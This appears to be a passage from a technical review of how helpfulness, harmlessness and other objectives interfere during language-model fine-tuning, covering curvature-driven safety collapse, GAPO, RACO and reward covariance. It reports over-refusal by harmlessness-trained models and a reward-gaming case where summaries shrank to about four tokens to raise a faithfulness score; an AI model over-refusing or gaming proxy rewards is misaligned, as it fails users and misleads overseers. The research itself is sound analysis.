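Legitimate fine-tuning data can also weaken safety even if its gradient doesn't initially oppose the safety gradient. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on curvature. They argue that safety depends on a few directions in parameter space where small changes damage it badly. A new task's gradient may start at right angles to those directions and then turn towards them during training.

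A two-parameter case shows the mechanism. Suppose the safety loss is ½x² and the new task's loss is xy − y, and training starts at (0, 0). The task's gradient there is (0, −1), which has no x component, so the first small step leaves the safety loss unchanged. But as y increases, the task's gradient gains an x component. After a short training time t, the parameters are approximately

$$x \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}t^2, \qquad y \approx t$$

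and the safety loss is about t⁴/8. Training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power growth for the early part of fine-tuning.

They describe the damage as inevitable, but their theorem assumes that the task's curvature pushes training towards the sensitive directions, which has to be checked for each task. In this example, the problem would also show up in the gradients during training. The cosine is undefined at the start, because the safety gradient is zero, but it falls to about −0.1 by t = 0.1. A method that measures the gradients at every step could respond to this, unlike one that measures them only once before training.

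Springer and colleagues tested a related score, which estimates how far fine-tuning moved the weights along the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and had another model rate how harmful their answers were. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones, with one exception. Under LoRA, it showed no clear relationship with harm. Computing the score requires the final weights, so it can be used to predict harm before a safety test, but only after fine-tuning.

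### Adjusting gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness

Several methods use the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives to find a better balance between them. An improvement in the final model may show that gradient conflict was limiting its performance, depending on what the method does with the gradients.

#### GAPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Their method, GAPO, builds on an older algorithm that takes the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients as the update direction. The shortest average leans towards whichever gradient is smallest, so an objective that has nearly finished training can dominate. GAPO corrects this by first dividing each gradient by a power p of its length:

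$$\text{step} \propto \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^{p}}$$

The weights α add up to 1 and make the sum as short as possible. To save memory, GAPO computes them from the model's last layer only.

With p = 1 and two objectives, both rescaled gradients have length 1. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length weights them equally, so this version of GAPO uses the same relative weights whether the objectives agree or conflict. The angle between the gradients affects only the length of the step. GAPO's success in this setting therefore can't show that resolving conflict helped, although it may show that balancing the sizes of the gradients did.

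The paper also reports results for models trained on each reward alone, which give another transfer matrix. All training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the test prompts came from both PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The scores are averages from the reward models, and higher is better.

| Trained on | Helpfulness, PKU | Harmlessness, PKU | Helpfulness, HH | Harmlessness, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
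| Neither | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Both, GAPO with p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |

Each specialist ended up worse than the starting model on the objective it wasn't trained on. On the PKU prompts, the joint model also fell short of both specialists. But on the HH prompts, it was more helpful than the model trained on helpfulness alone. HH-RLHF has separate prompts for testing helpfulness, so the two objectives may conflict mostly on prompts where safety is at stake.

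The paper also compared a version of the gradient method with adjustable preferences against an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards. The gradient method usually did better at weights of 40:60 and 60:40, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 20:80 and 80:20.

#### RACO

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* comes closer to testing for conflict. Its method, RACO, trains without a reward model, directly on pairs of answers that have a separate preference label for each objective. At each step, RACO computes the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. It then adds a correction that favours the objective the step would otherwise help least, but limits each objective's weight in the correction to the weight the user chose. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the unrestricted correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, RACO lowers the 0.7 to 0.2.

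One experiment trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the quality and length labels favored opposite summaries. At the start of training, the two losses have exactly opposite gradients on these pairs and identical gradients on the other 40%. If all the gradients had equal length and those from different pairs were orthogonal, the overall cosine would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A cosine this close to zero can therefore arise even when the objectives directly conflict on most examples.

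RACO achieved better combinations of quality and conciseness than a plain weighted sum of the losses, across five weightings and two models. The score for each objective was based on the probabilities the model gave to the two summaries:

$$m = \sigma\big(\log p(\text{preferred}) - \log p(\text{other})\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the labels are opposite, the scores for quality and conciseness add up to 1, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so no method can raise both scores on those pairs. If RACO beats another method on both average scores, it must have done better on the pairs where the objectives agree. The result may still be useful, but it doesn't mean RACO resolved the contradictions.

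A second experiment used helpfulness and harmlessness labels on the same pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. RACO again reached better trade-offs than the weighted sum, as measured by the reward models' scores. When another language model, told to prioritize harmlessness, compared the answers, RACO won most of the comparisons, but its win rate fell below 50% in several settings.

The paper proves that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the plain weighted loss is also zero. In the two-parameter example with targets A and B, RACO would stop at the origin, as ordinary joint training does. Any advantage must therefore come from reaching a different stationary point or from making faster progress before training stops. The comparison with the weighted sum is good evidence that adjusting the gradients helped in these runs, though the researchers also tuned the correction's strength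 for each model family.

#### Keeping the updates apart

Other methods keep the objectives' updates at right angles. *OrthAlign* (2025) gives helpfulness and harmlessness separate subspaces of the parameters. On one dataset, it raised the share of harmless answers from 66.5% with ordinary preference training to 88.1%, but the win rate for helpfulness fell from 72.3% to 69.9%. This result could be a move along the same trade-off curve. On a second dataset, harmlessness rose from 71.2% to 93.8% and helpfulness from 59.2% to 65.7%, which is better evidence of a reduced trade-off.

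*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) deals with the "alignment tax", the general ability that a model loses during safety training. It removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in a subspace associated with general abilities, and reports a better balance between safety and ability. Removing this part also shortens the safety updates, so a useful control would shorten them by the same amount without changing their direction.

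### Interference with little gradient conflict

The clearest comparison of joint and single-objective training in a language model comes from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026). Lu and Jiang used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding correctness, conciseness and clarity separately and all three together.

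| Trained on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% |
| Clarity only | 13.4% |
| Conciseness only | 0.0% |
| All three, weighted sum | 35.9% |

Joint training reduced accuracy by a third. The two accuracy curves were close early on, at 51% and 47%, and most of the gap opened later. Yet Lu and Jiang report that the objectives did not strongly conflict by the usual gradient-based definitions.

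Limited capacity doesn't explain the loss well. With a different 1.7-billion-parameter model and the same training procedure, eight of ten methods improved all three objectives together. Accuracy also fell during joint training in a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the 1.5-billion-parameter model that showed the loss. The training method can also matter. *Value Alignment Tax* found that when a model was trained to value power less, supervised fine-tuning and preference training produced different combinations of progress toward that goal and side effects on other values.

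#### Reward covariance

Lu and Jiang propose comparing rewards instead of gradients. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward r for one objective and a total score s for all of them. For a small update that favours high-scoring answers, the objective's average reward changes by

$$\Delta r \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[\text{Cov}(r, s)\right]$$

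The covariance between the total score and an objective is positive if answers with a high total also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose a model gives a long correct answer half the time and a short wrong one otherwise. The long answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for conciseness, and the short one scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 1.2 and 1 and the covariance with accuracy is 0.05, so accuracy improves. If conciseness counts double, the totals are 1.4 and 2 and the covariance is −0.15, so accuracy falls. The covariance takes the weights into account, unlike a gradient cosine between the two objectives.

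In practice, the formula detected some of the interference. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total score on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below where it started, while compliance with the instructions improved. But on the mathematics problems, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts and still fell from a peak of 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang attribute the failure to detect this drop to the formula covering only one update at a time, a limit it shares with lookahead affinity.

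One method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. This increased final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% but made responses somewhat less concise. A target within the covariance's normal range made no difference. The improvement came with targets so high that the covariance never reached them, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step until it made up 74% of the total. A fixed schedule of rising weights might have worked about as well.

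#### Right angles

*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compared the gradients from two parts of a language-model agent's output, its reasoning and its tool calls. The two gradients were nearly at right angles, while gradients for the same kind of output in different attempts pointed in similar directions, so noise alone didn't produce the right angles. The paper concludes that joint training forces a compromise that harms both skills. But a small step at right angles to another objective's gradient leaves that objective's loss almost unchanged, so the measurement shows that the skills need different updates, not that they conflict.

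### Which measurements the studies checked

| Study | Objectives | Measure | Check against the final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanwar and Atanasova | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Accuracy of specialists and mixed models | Measures the outcome directly |
| Yi and colleagues | A customer's task, safety | Gradient cosine | Projection reduced harm, but together with a new loss |
| Gao and colleagues | A task, safety | Sign of the dot product | Without projection, safety or accuracy was worse |
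| Springer and colleagues | Various tasks, safety | Movement along sensitive directions | Mostly tracked harm, except with LoRA |
| GAPO | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Gradient lengths in the last layer | Compared with specialists, but doesn't isolate conflict |
| RACO | Quality and conciseness; helpfulness and harmlessness | Gradients of both losses | Better trade-offs than a weighted sum |
| Lu and Jiang | Accuracy, conciseness, clarity | Reward covariance | Missed the largest loss of accuracy |

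None of these studies measured gradient cosines for many pairs of alignment objectives and correlated them with transfer gains, as Azorin and colleagues did for vision tasks. Such a study would be hard to interpret for three reasons.

### Different prompts for each objective

Helpfulness and harmlessness data often contain different prompts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) points out that the two parts of HH-RLHF differ both in their prompts and in what the labels reward. A low cosine between their gradients could therefore reflect only the difference in prompts, since questions about cooking and questions about weapons may involve different parameters.

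The same paper trained models on one objective and then another. With HH-RLHF, the second stage partly undid the first, but harmlessness stayed stable with PKU-SafeRLHF, where both labels apply to the same pairs of answers. This may be because HH-RLHF uses different prompts for the two objectives, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) deliberately computes its safety gradient only on harmful prompts and its utility gradient on general benchmarks. It then measures conflict in each attention head, a small component of a language model, as (1 − cosine)/2. Using separate prompts gives a purer refusal signal but makes it impossible to separate the effect of the objective from that of the prompts. One control would be to compute the gradient of a single objective on both sets of prompts. If those two gradients were already at right angles,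 a cosine near zero between safety and utility would not be evidence about the objectives.

### Noisy gradients in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, and their rewards determine the gradient. This sampling adds noise that fixed training examples don't have. If each objective uses separate answers, the noise pulls the measured cosine towards zero, as batch noise does.

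Using the same answers for both objectives introduces a different error. Let v_k be the gradient of the log-probability of answer k, and let a_k and b_k be the amounts by which its two rewards exceed their averages. The measured gradients are then

$$g_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k v_k, \qquad g_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k v_k$$

If the v_k have equal lengths and are at right angles, the cosine between g_A and g_B equals the correlation between the two rewards across the sampled answers. With eight answers to one prompt, the correlation between two unrelated rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.38, so the cosine could easily look like strong agreement or conflict by chance. With eight answers to each of 100 prompts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.04.

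The gradient also disappears when every sampled answer earns the same reward. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, conciseness started at its maximum score, so the cosine between the accuracy and conciseness gradients early in training would have been undefined or mostly noise. Yet conciseness later improved to the detriment of accuracy in many runs.

### Losses that stand in for an aim

A gradient is computed from the training loss, which is only a proxy for what the developers want. In the reward-model study, for example, the harmlessness specialists learned to prefer refusing harmless questions that merely sounded alarming. Someone who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless wants those questions answered, so the two aims agree on them even though the trained models disagreed almost completely. A gradient cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness losses could therefore show a severe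 conflict that better training data would remove.

Rewards can also improve while the intended result gets worse. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to write summaries, the average length fell from 44 tokens to about 4. The score for faithfulness to the source rose because such short summaries can contain few false statements, but the score for covering the source's content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Without a reward for coverage, comparing the remaining gradients would not have revealed the problem.

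Scoring the final model with the reward used to train it doesn't solve this. In the GAPO study, the reward models gave the p = 1 and p = 2 versions about equal scores overall, but GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training, gave the p = 1 version a much higher score.
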